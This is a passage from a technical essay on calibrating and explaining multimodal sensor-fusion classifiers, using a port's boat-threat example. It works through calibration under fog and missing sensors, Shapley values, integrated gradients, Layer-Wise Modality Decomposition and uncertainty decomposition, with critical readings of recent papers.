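A single temperature suits a classifier that is overconfident everywhere, for instance because two of its sensors share a cue. At the port, the pooled confidence is already right, so the best single temperature is 1, which changes nothing. Separate temperatures for clear weather and fog would work, with a $T$ of about 0.75 in clear weather turning 0.90 into 0.95 and a $T$ of about 2.6 in fog turning it into 0.70.

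Calibrating separately for each condition requires labelled cases from each one, and the number of conditions multiplies. Chlon, Chlon and Awada (2025), in *AECF*, point out that a classifier with $M$ sensors is in effect $2^M - 1$ classifiers, one for each set of sensors that might be working, and that ordinary temperature scaling calibrates only the one with all of them. Three sensors make seven sets, so two kinds of weather require fourteen calibrations. The port may have encountered some of those situations only twice.

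*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) calibrates separately for each set of sensors present. It uses conformal prediction (discussed later, under uncertainty) to guarantee how often a set of candidate labels contains the true one, so it doesn't correct the single probability on the screen. It also chooses the calibration only by which sensors are present, so a camera in fog gets the same calibration as one in clear weather.

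### When a sensor drops out or disagrees

If a classifier adds up evidence, losing a sensor that agreed with the others lowers its confidence, because the sum has one fewer term. Many networks average instead. In Li, Chen and Han's *SimMLM* (2025), each modality has its own network, and a gating network assigns the modalities weights that add up to one. When a modality is missing, its weight becomes zero and the other weights increase to keep the total at one.

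Suppose a radar and a camera each give log-odds of 2 for "threat". Their weighted average is 2 whatever the weights, so the confidence is 0.88. If the camera fails, the confidence is still 0.88. If the classifier added the log-odds instead, its confidence would drop from 0.98 to 0.88. Nothing in the averaging formula lowers the confidence when a sensor fails, so the network has to learn to do this during training.

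Networks often fail to learn that losing a modality should not make them more confident. In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed modalities one at a time and counted how often confidence rose. They tested two classifiers designed for incomplete data on five datasets, including faces, handwritten digits and malware. Confidence rose in 2.8 to 44.4 per cent of cases, and the same classifier produced both extremes, one on a dataset of birds and the other on a dataset of other animals. The classifiers relied too heavily on different modalities in different cases, so giving one modality less weight in every case would not have helped.

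Ma and colleagues go too far in treating every such rise as a fault. In the earlier boat example, the radar and camera readings suggested a threat, while the transponder broadcast a fishing registration. With all three readings, the probability of a threat was 0.47, so the answer was "harmless" at 0.53. Without the transponder, the answer becomes "threat" at 0.73. Confidence has risen, and both figures are correct under the example's assumptions. Extra information raises a calibrated classifier's confidence on average, but a reading that contradicts the others should lower it. Some of the 44 per cent may therefore be legitimate, but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

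Comparing confidence with accuracy after a sensor is lost is a better test. Chlon and colleagues did this with pairs of written and spoken digits. A network that weighted both modalities equally was right in only 55.4 per cent of cases when it had just the image, and its expected calibration error was 24 percentage points. Weak baselines may partly explain the size of the failure, since their image-only network got just 78.6 per cent right on digits that simple networks usually read almost perfectly.

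*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked four general-purpose models that take in text, images and sound to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. When the experimenters corrupted all the inputs at once, average ECE rose from 5.8 to 10.5 points, and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17 to 32 per cent. These ratings are self-reports on a three-step scale, which are very different from a radar classifier's probability. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) describes related overconfidence in models trained on images and text that then receive only text.

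### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is to hide modalities at random during training, so that the network learns which inputs it can classify without them. In Chlon and colleagues' digit test, this raised accuracy on the image alone to 98.1 per cent and cut the ECE from 24 points to 0.9. Their own method, which adds a penalty when confidence is higher with fewer modalities, cut the ECE to 0.2.

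Results were more modest on harder data, when Chlon and colleagues used photographs with captions and hid half of the inputs. The full method had an ECE of 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 without the gate. This is a reduction of less than a third, although they describe it as twice as good. A version without one of the method's main components did slightly better, at 1.8.

Ma and colleagues had introduced a similar penalty. For a smaller set of modalities $\mathbb{T}$ contained in a larger set $\mathbb{S}$, it is

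$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{Conf}(\mathbb{T}) - \text{Conf}(\mathbb{S})\bigr)$$

It reduced the share of cases with rising confidence from 44.4 to 29.0 per cent on the animal data, and from 39.2 to 8.4 per cent for the other classifier on the malware data. It also made the classifiers more resistant to noise, raising accuracy from 72.5 to 81.4 per cent with heavy noise on both modalities of the bird data. But the penalty applies even when the extra modality correctly lowers confidence, so it would push the port's classifier away from the correct answer of 0.53 for the boat with the fishing registration.

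SimMLM's penalty compares loss, a measure of how far the output is from the true label, instead of confidence. It applies when the loss is greater with more modalities than with fewer. No penalty therefore applies when an accurate transponder signal lowers the confidence in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues report lower calibration error as a side benefit.

A model that stays accurate when sensors are missing may still state a confidence that does not match its error rate. The object detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), which was also trained with missing sensors, kept 87.9 per cent of its overall detection score without its cameras and 79.7 per cent without LiDAR. A supervisor would still need to know whether its confidence fell along with its score.

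### Learned trust weights

Instead of waiting for a sensor to vanish, a network can estimate how far to trust each input in each case. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *RiVaT-Fuse*, do this for photographs of the retina and patient records, which they merge to grade diabetic eye disease. The network summarises the image as a list of numbers $z_I$ and the record as a list $z_M$. It then looks for a fused summary $h$ that stays close to both, with trust matrices $P_I$ and $P_M$ setting how much each kind of disagreement costs. The answer is the solution of

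$$(P_I + P_M + \lambda I)\,h = P_I z_I + P_M z_M + \Psi$$

where $\Psi$ carries learned interactions between image and record, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps $h$ from growing too large.

If each list is replaced by a single number and there are no interactions, $h$ is nearly a weighted average. If the image gives 2 with a trust of 3 and the record gives −2 with a trust of 1, then $h$ is (6 − 2)/4.1, or about 0.98. If a blurred photograph lowers the trust in the image to 1, $h$ drops to 0. Full matrices let the network give more weight to the image on some features and to the record on others.

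Three scores between 0 and 1 set the trust. One is meant to track image reliability, one is meant to track uncertainty, and one mostly measures how many fields of the record are filled in. The network learns the two image scores from the grading task alone, with no labels for image quality. Xu and colleagues call the method "reliability-calibrated" but say the term describes how trust is adjusted and doesn't mean the scores are calibrated probabilities.

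The output isn't especially well calibrated either. RiVaT-Fuse graded 86.9 per cent of 742 test photographs correctly, more than any of the three networks that Xu and colleagues adapted for comparison, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.1 points. MADDi, the most accurate of those three, graded 84.2 per cent correctly with an ECE of 3.3 points, while the other two had ECEs of about 17. Each network was trained only once, so the order could change if they were retrained. Xu and colleagues also fit a temperature for each task but report the unscaled probabilities as their main results.

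They report their tests of the trust scores with unusual frankness. When they added noise to the photographs, the reliability score fell, as it should, but so did the uncertainty score. Under the heaviest noise, agreement with the true grades fell from 0.85 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect. With the trust scores frozen at their noise-free values, agreement was 0.33, so adapting them helped little. When they replaced entries in the record with another patient's, the completeness score barely changed, because it measures whether a field is filled in, not whether it is true. A transponder broadcasting a false registration would pass the same check.

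One result repeats the fog problem. The network missed five of the 54 photographs that showed macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, and all five had lower uncertainty scores than any of the 49 it caught. Overall, though, the score looked good at picking out the network's errors for this condition.

Trust scores for different sensors may not share a scale. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), the LiDAR score varied over a wider range than the camera score under matched damage, partly because the two were trained with different objectives. A display showing both scores could therefore make the camera look less damaged than it was. Some faults, such as a shift in colour, hardly changed the camera's score.

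Downweighting bad inputs can protect accuracy. The method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) lost 1.2 points on a 3D scene-labelling score when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong baseline. But a network must also identify which input is bad. Roheda and colleagues flag a sensor as damaged when its estimate of what the sensors have in common drifts from the others' estimates. This works for a broken radar, but if a disguised boat has fooled every sensor except one, the same test could flag the only sensor that is right.

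### A correct explanation of a wrong number

Suppose the port's classifier issues an alert in fog. It starts from even odds and adds 1.5 to the log-odds for the camera and 0.7 for the radar. The total is 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. The display reports that about two-thirds of the total came from the camera, which correctly describes the calculation.

But such alerts are right only 70 per cent of the time in fog, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.85. If fog has spoiled only the camera's evidence, the radar's 0.7 still holds and the camera contributes about 0.15, so most of the real evidence came from the radar. A supervisor who followed the display and double-checked the camera picture would be checking the sensor that provided the least evidence.

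Correcting the total confidence doesn't correct each sensor's share of it. Dividing by the fog temperature of 2.6 reduces the camera's score from 1.5 to 0.58 and the radar's from 0.7 to 0.27, so the display shows an accurate 70 per cent but still attributes two-thirds of it to the camera. To get both right, the designer has to calibrate each sensor's score for foggy conditions before adding the scores together, which requires a separate score for each sensor, as in late fusion.

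## Tracing a learned network's output to its sensors

Most recent networks merge features, so unlike a late-fusion system they contain no separate score for each sensor. A single artificial neuron is enough to show why. This one receives a feature $c$ from the camera and a feature $r$ from the radar, adds them, subtracts 3 and passes on the result if it is positive:

$$y = \max(0,\ c + r - 3)$$

The output is 1 when both features are 2, and 0 when one is 2 and the other is 0. Because the 1 requires both sensors, the neuron's arithmetic doesn't determine how much of it came from the camera. A real network stacks many layers of such neurons. After the merging layer, every neuron receives numbers that depend on both sensors, so no weight in those layers applies to the camera alone.

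Any list of evidence for such a network therefore comes from a separate calculation that divides the output among the inputs. The result is called an attribution. Several rules can be used to divide the output, and they give different results even for this neuron, so "camera 50 per cent" on a display means little to anyone who doesn't know which rule produced it.

### Removing a sensor

The simplest rule, called ablation, is to remove one sensor and measure how much the output changes. In the port example, the radar, the camera and the silent transponder together raised the probability of a threat from 0.100 to 0.889. Without the radar the probability is 0.571, a drop of 0.317; without the camera it is 0.667, a drop of 0.222; and without the transponder it is 0.727, a drop of 0.162. These drops add up to 0.70, less than the total rise of 0.789, so they can't serve as shares of it. For the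 neuron, removing either sensor lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the drops add up to 2, which is more than the whole output.

An engineer can leave a term out of the port's formula, but a network needs a number in every input slot, so the engineer has to choose a replacement value, and that choice can decide the result. For example, the transponder's silence tripled the odds of a threat. If a network represents silence as a row of zeros and the engineer "removes" the transponder by feeding in zeros, the output stays the same and the test will show that the transponder had no effect. Zeros in the radar channel can also mislead, because they can look like open water.

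The engineer could instead feed in an average reading or a reading from another boat. The other boat's reading is realistic by itself, but it may create a combination that never appeared in training, such as a speedboat's radar track with a picture of a moored barge. A network trained with some sensors hidden has learned to handle missing readings, so it is the easiest kind to test by removing a sensor's input.

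Another option is to train a second network without the sensor and compare the two. In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) say it would be a clear error to credit the radar whenever a fused network detects a vehicle that a camera-only network misses. The two networks learned from different inputs and may use the camera differently.

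Retraining also measures whether an input is useful, not whether the network uses it. In the experiments on diabetic eye disease described earlier, Xu and colleagues trained a network on retinal photographs alone, and it graded 83.4 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Four simple networks that merged the photographs with patient records scored between 81.0 and 82.8 per cent, on slightly different training schedules. The records evidently didn't help these networks, but any of the four may still have relied on them heavily, and a doctor checking a doubtful grade would want to know whether it did.

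### Shapley values over sensors

The drops failed to add up because each one depends on which other sensors are present. Lloyd Shapley, an economist and mathematician, proposed a way round this in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team. The rule adds the members one at a time, records what each one adds on arrival, and averages over every order in which they could arrive. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the sensors in group $S$ are present, and $n$ sensors in all, sensor $i$ receives

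$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

(The same average summarised the weights in a Choquet integral earlier.) Three sensors have six possible orders. For the port's radar the calculation is:

| Sensors already present | Probability without radar | Probability with radar | Rise | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 2 of 6 |
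| Camera | 0.308 | 0.727 | 0.420 | 1 of 6 |
| Transponder | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 1 of 6 |
| Camera and transponder | 0.571 | 0.889 | 0.317 | 2 of 6 |

The weighted average of the rises is 0.345. The same calculation gives 0.251 for the camera and 0.192 for the transponder. The three values add up to the full rise of 0.789, apart from rounding.

On the log-odds scale, each reading adds the same amount in every order, so no averaging is needed. The radar adds 7.78 decibans, the camera 6.02 and the transponder 4.77. The two scales give nearly the same shares of the total here. For example, the radar gets 44 per cent of the rise in probability and 42 per cent of the decibans.

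A change elsewhere in the case can alter a sensor's Shapley value on the probability scale without altering its weight in decibans. If the same boat, with the same three readings, is at a port where half of such boats are threats, the radar's weight is still 7.78 decibans, but its Shapley value falls from 0.345 to 0.200, because the probability started at 0.5 and had less room to rise. A supervisor who compared the displays for the two ports could easily mistake this for weaker radar evidence at the second. The probability scale can also make independent sensors look as if they interact. Without the transponder, the radar and camera together raise the probability by 0.12 more than the sum of their separate increases, but with the transponder already counted, they raise it by 0.10 less than that sum.

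Decibans suit someone who wants to check a sensor, because the figure for each reading doesn't depend on the other readings. Probability points relate more directly to the decision, but they can mislead a supervisor who uses them to predict what would happen if a sensor failed. Subtracting the radar's 0.345 from 0.889 gives 0.544, but the classifier's output without the radar is 0.571.

When the radar and camera were correlated because both responded to the boat's speed, their combined likelihood ratio was 8 instead of 24, and the final probability was 0.727. In this case, the rules rank the sensors differently.

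| | Radar | Camera | Transponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability if removed | 0.156 | 0.061 | 0.257 |
| Shapley value, probability | 0.249 | 0.155 | 0.224 |
| Shapley value, decibans | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The transponder is the weakest sensor by itself, but removing it lowers the probability the most because the radar and camera provide partly the same evidence. It is the only sensor whose removal takes the probability below one half, to 0.471. If two sensors were perfect copies, each would score zero on a removal test, however much the network relied on them. Shapley values avoid this problem by splitting the shared evidence between the sensors. The camera contributes 6.0 decibans if it is added before the radar and 1.2 if it is added after, and its Shapley value is the average.

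This matters for a common check on attributions, which is to delete the input with the most credit and see whether the answer changes. The Shapley values would fail this check, since the radar has the most credit and the answer without it is still "threat", with probability 0.571. But the radar and the transponder top different lists because the lists measure different things. Deleting sensors in groups is a fairer test. Deleting both the radar and the camera lowers the probability of "threat" to 0.250.

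### Objections to Shapley explanations

The amount of computation is a weak objection to calculating exact values for whole sensors when nobody needs the answer within milliseconds. An exact calculation needs the network's output for every possible group of inputs, which Park and colleagues count as $2^M$ runs for $M$ sensors. Three sensors need eight runs, and ten need 1,024. The pixels of an image would need too many runs, so software has to estimate their values from samples.

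The more serious objections concern absent inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both usual ways of filling them in have faults. Suppose a network ignores its camera and relies on the radar. One method fills in missing radar readings with values that are plausible given the camera's reading. A picture of an attack craft makes a fast radar track more likely, so adding the camera raises the expected output, and the camera gets credit even though the network never uses it. The other method draws the missing readings from all boats, regardless of the camera's reading. This gives the camera zero credit, but it tests the network on combinations of readings that no real boat could produce.

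*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) defends the second approach. It treats attribution as a causal question about how the network's output changes when someone sets an input to a given value. On that view, it is legitimate to test the network on an impossible boat, just as an engineer may test a circuit with voltages it will never carry. I find this persuasive for an engineer looking for a fault, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, because part of the credit shown on the display may come from the network's erratic behaviour on boats that could not exist.

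In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) constructed small classifiers in which an input that is irrelevant to the answer gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. This can happen because a Shapley value is an average over many hypothetical cases, and an input that is irrelevant to the case at hand may matter in those. Marques-Silva and other colleagues have since proposed averaging a different quantity and report that this avoids the known bad cases. The 2023 examples show that a larger Shapley value doesn't prove that an input is more relevant, but they don't show how often irrelevant inputs get larger values than relevant ones in classifiers trained on sensor data.

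Kumar and colleagues also doubt that one number per input gives people what they want from an explanation. For the neuron, Shapley's rule assigns 0.5 to each sensor. A neuron that added half of a camera signal to half of a radar signal could receive the same values, even though it would keep half its output if either sensor failed and the original neuron would not. An interaction index for each pair of inputs can show this difference, but it makes the list longer.

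### Saliency maps and a hidden vehicle

Some methods look inside the network instead of switching inputs on and off. The basic tool is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. A saliency map colours each pixel by its gradient or a related quantity. VADR, the method for video and audio networks, draws such a map for each modality.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for contribution. While the neuron's output is positive, its gradient is 1 with respect to both the camera and radar features, even if the camera feature is 10 and the radar feature is 0.1.

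An early test on fused sensors used recordings of vehicles trying to hide, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Michigan Tech Research Institute released in 2019. In the recordings, up to five ground vehicles drive behind trees, enter a garage and swap places there. In *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*, Vakil, Blasch and colleagues trained networks to track a chosen vehicle with one video camera and three passive radio sensors, which receive signals without transmitting any. They reduced the video to moving objects and turned the radio signals into histograms.

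The saliency maps were blank when the network used only radio data. Its F1 score, which combines missed targets and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was often below 0.5 on those data, and Vakil and colleagues concluded that its outputs were guesses that relied on no feature. They also could not get their saliency method to work on two separate inputs, so they laid each radio histogram over the matching video frame, trained a network on the combined picture, and checked whether the highlighted pixels lay on a vehicle or on the histogram.

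Each of three scenarios produced 1,120 of these pictures. When the target was in plain view, most maps highlighted the video. When the target was out of sight and a similar vehicle was on screen, many maps highlighted both kinds of data. Few maps highlighted mainly the histogram. This is the pattern one would hope for, but Vakil and colleagues sorted the maps by eye, knew where the vehicles were, and describe the sorting as subjective. Because of the overlay, the maps also explain only the combined-picture network, which mostly scored in the low to middle 0.8s and reached 0.9 at best. Their best fusion network scored 1.0, and the maps can't show how it used the radio data.

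*Finding Explanations in AI Fusion of Electro-Optical/Passive Radio-Frequency Data* (Vakil, Blasch and colleagues, 2023), a later study, examined a network with the perfect score. The network had four inputs: the processed video, the radio histograms, and a second version of each produced by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of two data sets that vary together most closely. An explanation program approximated the network with representative examples and gave each input a weight for each vehicle.

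The camera saw one vehicle, a truck in the busiest scenario, less than any other. For this truck, the processed video and the correlated radio input each had a weight of 0.134, compared with 0.042 for the correlated video and 0.008 for the plain radio histogram. Vakil and colleagues infer that the correlated radio data contained enough information about the truck for the network to give it the same weight as the processed video.

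The weights may not support that much. Canonical correlation analysis selects radio combinations that match the video, so the "radio" input depends partly on the camera, which a single weight doesn't show. The four weights add up to 0.32 for this truck and to 0.73 for a vehicle in another scenario, so they aren't shares of one output. Some of the published weights are also identical to seven decimal places for different vehicles in different scenarios, which would be very unlikely if the program had computed each one separately. A simple check would have been to blank the correlated radio input and see whether the network lost the truck.

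### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, turns sensitivities into contributions that add up. It starts from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, collecting the gradient along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

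For the neuron, both features start at zero and rise together to 2. The gradient is zero for the first three quarters of the path because the features' sum is still below 3. Over the last quarter, the gradient is 1 for both features, so each sensor receives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the two shares add up to the neuron's output of 1.

In the port example, the method raises all three weights of evidence together from zero and attributes 0.331 to the radar, 0.256 to the camera and 0.203 to the transponder. These values also add up to 0.789, but they differ from the Shapley values because they keep the proportions of the log-odds scale. At least two different attributions therefore sum to the output for the same boat, so having the correct sum does not show that an attribution is right.

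A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so the parts may not add up to the total. Xu and colleagues report this error for RiVaT-Fuse, their network for diabetic eye disease. With 256 steps and a blurred copy of the photograph as the reference, the error stayed below 2.6 per cent for all 24 outputs examined in eight detailed cases. It was larger in a broader set of cases with fewer steps, and they marked those individually. A display that shows "camera 60 per cent" when the parts miss the total by a tenth should also show that error, or the calculation should use more steps.

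A small error shows only that the computer has calculated the integral accurately. Someone still has to choose the reference image, and the map depends on that choice. A blurred copy of the retinal image keeps the overall colour and brightness, so using it as the reference produces a map that shows what the fine detail contributed to the network's output but omits any contribution from overall colour and brightness.

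Xu and colleagues handled the patient records differently, replacing one field at a time with values from other patients. Diabetes duration, age, insulin, education and sex ranked highest for the grading task. When they repeated the calculation with a separate group of 64 donors, the full ranking was similar (rank correlation 0.89). Because they used one method for the pictures and another for the records, nobody can add the results to calculate how much of a grade came from the photograph.

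The equation that RiVaT-Fuse solves for its fused summary allows a division that comes closer. Its right-hand side is a sum of five terms: one from the image, one from the record and three for interactions. Solving the equation separately for each term gives five parts that add up exactly to the summary. The parts can be negative, and one part's share can exceed 100 per cent. However, the division treats the trust matrices as fixed, while the network sets them for each case using both the image and the record. The division also covers only the internal summary, which is one step before the grade.

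### Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition

Park and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole network, holding fixed whatever would stop the parts from adding up. Their method, Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition (LMD), needs no retraining and does not change the network's outputs.

1. Run the network normally on all the sensors. At each activation (the step that, like the neuron's "pass on if positive", bends a straight-line relationship), record the ratio of output to input. For the neuron's rule this ratio is 1 if it let the signal through and 0 if it blocked it. In layers that rescale their input by its current spread, record the spread.
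2. Replace each activation by multiplication with its recorded ratio, and each spread by the recorded value. The network is now linear, so it treats a sum of signals as the sum of its treatments of each one.
3. Run this linear version with the camera features, the radar features and the network's built-in constants kept apart.

The parts then add up to the original output:

$$F(x_C, x_R) = h_C + h_R + h_b$$

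Here $h_C$ is the camera's part, $h_R$ is the radar's part, and $h_b$ is the part from the constants, which Park and colleagues call the bias. The method needs two passes through the network regardless of the number of sensors, whereas Shapley values need $2^M$ passes for $M$ sensors.

When both features are 2, the neuron's sum is 1. The neuron passes this sum on unchanged, so the recorded ratio is 1.

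| Rule | Camera | Radar | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| LMD | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

LMD correctly reports what went into the sum. But a display that left out the constant would show two contributions of 2 for an output of 1. Now let the camera feature be 4 and the radar feature −2. The sum is −1, the neuron blocks it, and LMD multiplies everything by 0, so both sensors get a part of 0. Yet without the radar the output would have been 1. The radar suppressed the camera's signal, and LMD gives no sign of it at this neuron. (Integrated gradients from zero misses it too. Shapley's rule gives the camera 0.5 and the radar −0.5.)

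Park and colleagues tested LMD on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. The network produces an overhead map of the road and scores each patch for the presence of a vehicle, so LMD can split each patch's score between the sensors. In one example, the radar's part of the score indicates a vehicle that the camera's part only weakly supports.

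For a numerical test, they replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment and compared each part before and after, over 6,019 samples. The replaced sensor's part should change, giving a correlation near 0, while the other parts should stay the same, giving a correlation of 1.

| Sensors in the network | Data replaced | Correlation of replaced parts | Correlation of the remaining part |
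|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| All three | Radar and LiDAR | 0.04 and 0.20 | 1.00 |
| | Camera and LiDAR | 0.15 and 0.23 | 1.00 |
| | Camera and radar | 0.14 and 0.03 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores of 1.00 in the last column show only that the software does the algebra correctly. When Park and colleagues put in the replacement data, they kept the ratios recorded from the original data. In a linear network with fixed ratios, the camera's part is computed from the camera's features alone, so new radar data can't affect it. In the real network, new radar data would switch some neurons on and others off, which would change what happens to the camera's signal.

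The comparison with ordinary networks has the same weakness, because those recomputed at least some of their ratios or spreads for each input. When Park and colleagues replaced the radar data in the unmodified camera-and-radar network, the camera-based prediction kept a correlation of only 0.76. That gap may well measure genuine interaction between the sensors, which LMD has frozen out of view. (The averages for the partly frozen networks are also the same to two decimals for radar and for LiDAR, which looks like a copying slip.)

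The other column is more informative. The correlation of 0.05 means that the radar's part follows the radar data and isn't mostly a fixed pattern. The camera's 0.44 in the LiDAR network is harder to interpret, because road scenes resemble each other and some of the map may look similar for any picture.

**Where the interactions go.** In the published maps, the part from the constants can locate vehicles to some extent, even though LMD computes it without any sensor data. Park and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recorded ratios. The sensor data determined which neurons were open in the first pass, and the constants then flow through that pattern and reproduce some of it. The "neither sensor" part therefore contains information from both sensors, and a supervisor would be wrong to treat it as background.

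How much ends up in $h_b$ depends on the rule for assigning constants. Park and colleagues tried assigning the constants in one type of layer entirely to $h_b$ and also dividing them equally among all the parts. With equal division, the correlation of the radar's part after its data were replaced rose from 0.15 to 0.50, because the part now included constants that don't depend on the data. They prefer the rules that separate the sensors most cleanly. The parts add up to the output under either rule, so checking the sum can't show which rule is right.

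Networks that use attention, which multiplies features together to determine what to emphasise, are harder to split by sensor because the product of a camera feature and a radar feature belongs to neither sensor. LMD puts such products in $h_b$ too, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't fully assign them to one sensor.

They also make a case against Shapley values. After they replaced the radar data, the camera's Shapley attributions correlated only 0.69 with the originals. Using LMD first and then applying Shapley's rule to the constants alone raised the correlation to 0.94. They take the higher figure as better separation, but a Shapley value is supposed to change when the sensors affect each other's contribution. If the port's silent transponder starts broadcasting a fishing registration, the radar's Shapley value on the probability scale falls from 0.345 to 0.308,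 although the radar reading is the same, and both figures are correct. Stability is useful for isolating a faulty sensor, but it isn't evidence that the attribution describes what the network does when its inputs change.

The port can at least test any attribution for its own network. For a sample of logged boats, an engineer can delete the data from the sensor given the most credit, rerun the original network with nothing frozen, and compare the change in output with the change from deleting the least-credited sensor's data. Repeating the test with two or three different stand-ins for the missing data would show whether the result depends on the stand-in. Deleting sensors in pairs would show whether a second sensor was making up for the loss of the first.

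### Explanations learned from attributions

A supervisor might prefer an explanation in words to a set of percentages. In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write one for data from wearable motion sensors, such as accelerometers on the back and arms. The model outputs the wearer's activity and its reasoning in steps, which go from observations (such as "periodic arm acceleration") to intermediate conclusions ("rhythmic arm swings") to the activity label. Each conclusion is linked to the observations it is based on.

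Rastogi and colleagues calculated which sensors and moments mattered to a separate activity classifier, using the geometric mean of integrated gradients and Shapley values. A large language model turned the highest-scoring stretches into written reasoning, and the small model learned to produce the same kind of text directly from sensor data. The small model calculates no attributions in use, so its sentences imitate explanations of another classifier's decisions, and the method does not guarantee that they describe its own.

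The small model recognises activities with an average accuracy of 84.4 per cent over seven public datasets. When Rastogi and colleagues retrained it on randomly shuffled attributions, its accuracy was 82.2 per cent, slightly better than the 81.6 per cent it reached with genuine integrated gradients alone. The model could therefore name the activity nearly as well after learning from explanations that identified the wrong evidence. The agreement between its stated observations and the reference explanations fell more sharply, from 21.5 to 8.7 on a scale of 100.

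Five experts rated how well the sensor data supported the evidence cited in the explanations, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the full version to one trained without attributions in 82 per cent of judgements. These results are encouraging for readability and for accuracy about the signal. But a rater who sees rhythmic arm movement in the data can confirm only that the movement is there. Testing whether the model relied on it would require removing the arm sensor's data and checking whether the label changes.

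The observations are also little help in spotting a wrong label. Their agreement with the reference, averaged over four language-model judges, was 30.8 when the label was right and 26.3 when it was wrong. The summary sentence near the end of each explanation agreed with the reference in 89 per cent of cases when the label was right and 15 per cent when it was wrong. This gap is to be expected, since a summary written to support the wrong activity will naturally differ from the reference, and it is of little use to a supervisor in the field, who has no reference to compare the summary with.

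## Explaining why the classifier is unsure

The methods described so far explain the classifier's answer. Explaining its doubt about that answer is a separate task, and can point to a different sensor. For example, the classifier answered "harmless" with a confidence of 0.53 for the boat whose transponder broadcast a fishing registration while its radar and camera readings suggested a threat.

The transponder is the only sensor that supports "harmless". The radar reading lowers the confidence most. The confidence would be 0.87 without the radar reading and 0.82 without the camera reading. A display that showed only the transponder's contribution would leave out the two readings that an officer most needs to check.

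### Ambiguous readings and unfamiliar cases

Data uncertainty comes from ambiguous or noisy readings. At long range, a trawler and a patrol boat may both appear as the same few pixels, and no amount of training would separate them. Model uncertainty comes from too little relevant training, as when a new type of hull resembles nothing in the training data. (The research literature calls the two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

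One way to separate them is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The members of such an ensemble tend to agree on inputs like those in training and to diverge on others. The separation uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, it is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, use the standard decomposition:

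$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

Here $p_m$ is the set of probabilities from member $m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ members. The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy is the data uncertainty, and the remainder $I$, called the mutual information, is the model uncertainty. The model uncertainty is zero when all the members give the same probabilities.

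| | Members' probability of a threat | Average | Total (bits) | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Boat B | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A display that showed only the average would look the same for both boats, but they call for different actions. For boat A, the supervisor could take another reading, preferably from a closer camera or a different kind of sensor. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for the readings already taken, though the literature often calls it simply irreducible. For boat B, another picture from the same camera would probably be just as unfamiliar to the networks. The supervisor would do better to refer the case to someone who knows the type of vessel, and engineers could add examples of such vessels to the training data.

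A low value of $I$ is weaker evidence than a high one, because the ensemble's members share their training data. If none of the training pictures showed fog, all the members may make the same mistake in fog with the same confidence. Switching off random parts of a single network can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation, but it tends to understate model uncertainty, according to Moayedikia.

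### The nearest clear case

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Getting a CLUE* that when a network is unsure, explaining its uncertainty is more useful than explaining its answer. The answer may depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random initial weights, so an explanation of it would partly describe those details.

The CLUE method searches for the smallest plausible change to the input that would make the network sure. It needs a generative model, in this case a variational autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's two networks compresses an input into a short code, and the other, the decoder $g$, turns a code back into a realistic input.

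1. Compress the uncertain input $x_0$ into a code $z$.
2. Decode it into an input $g(z)$ and run the classifier on that.
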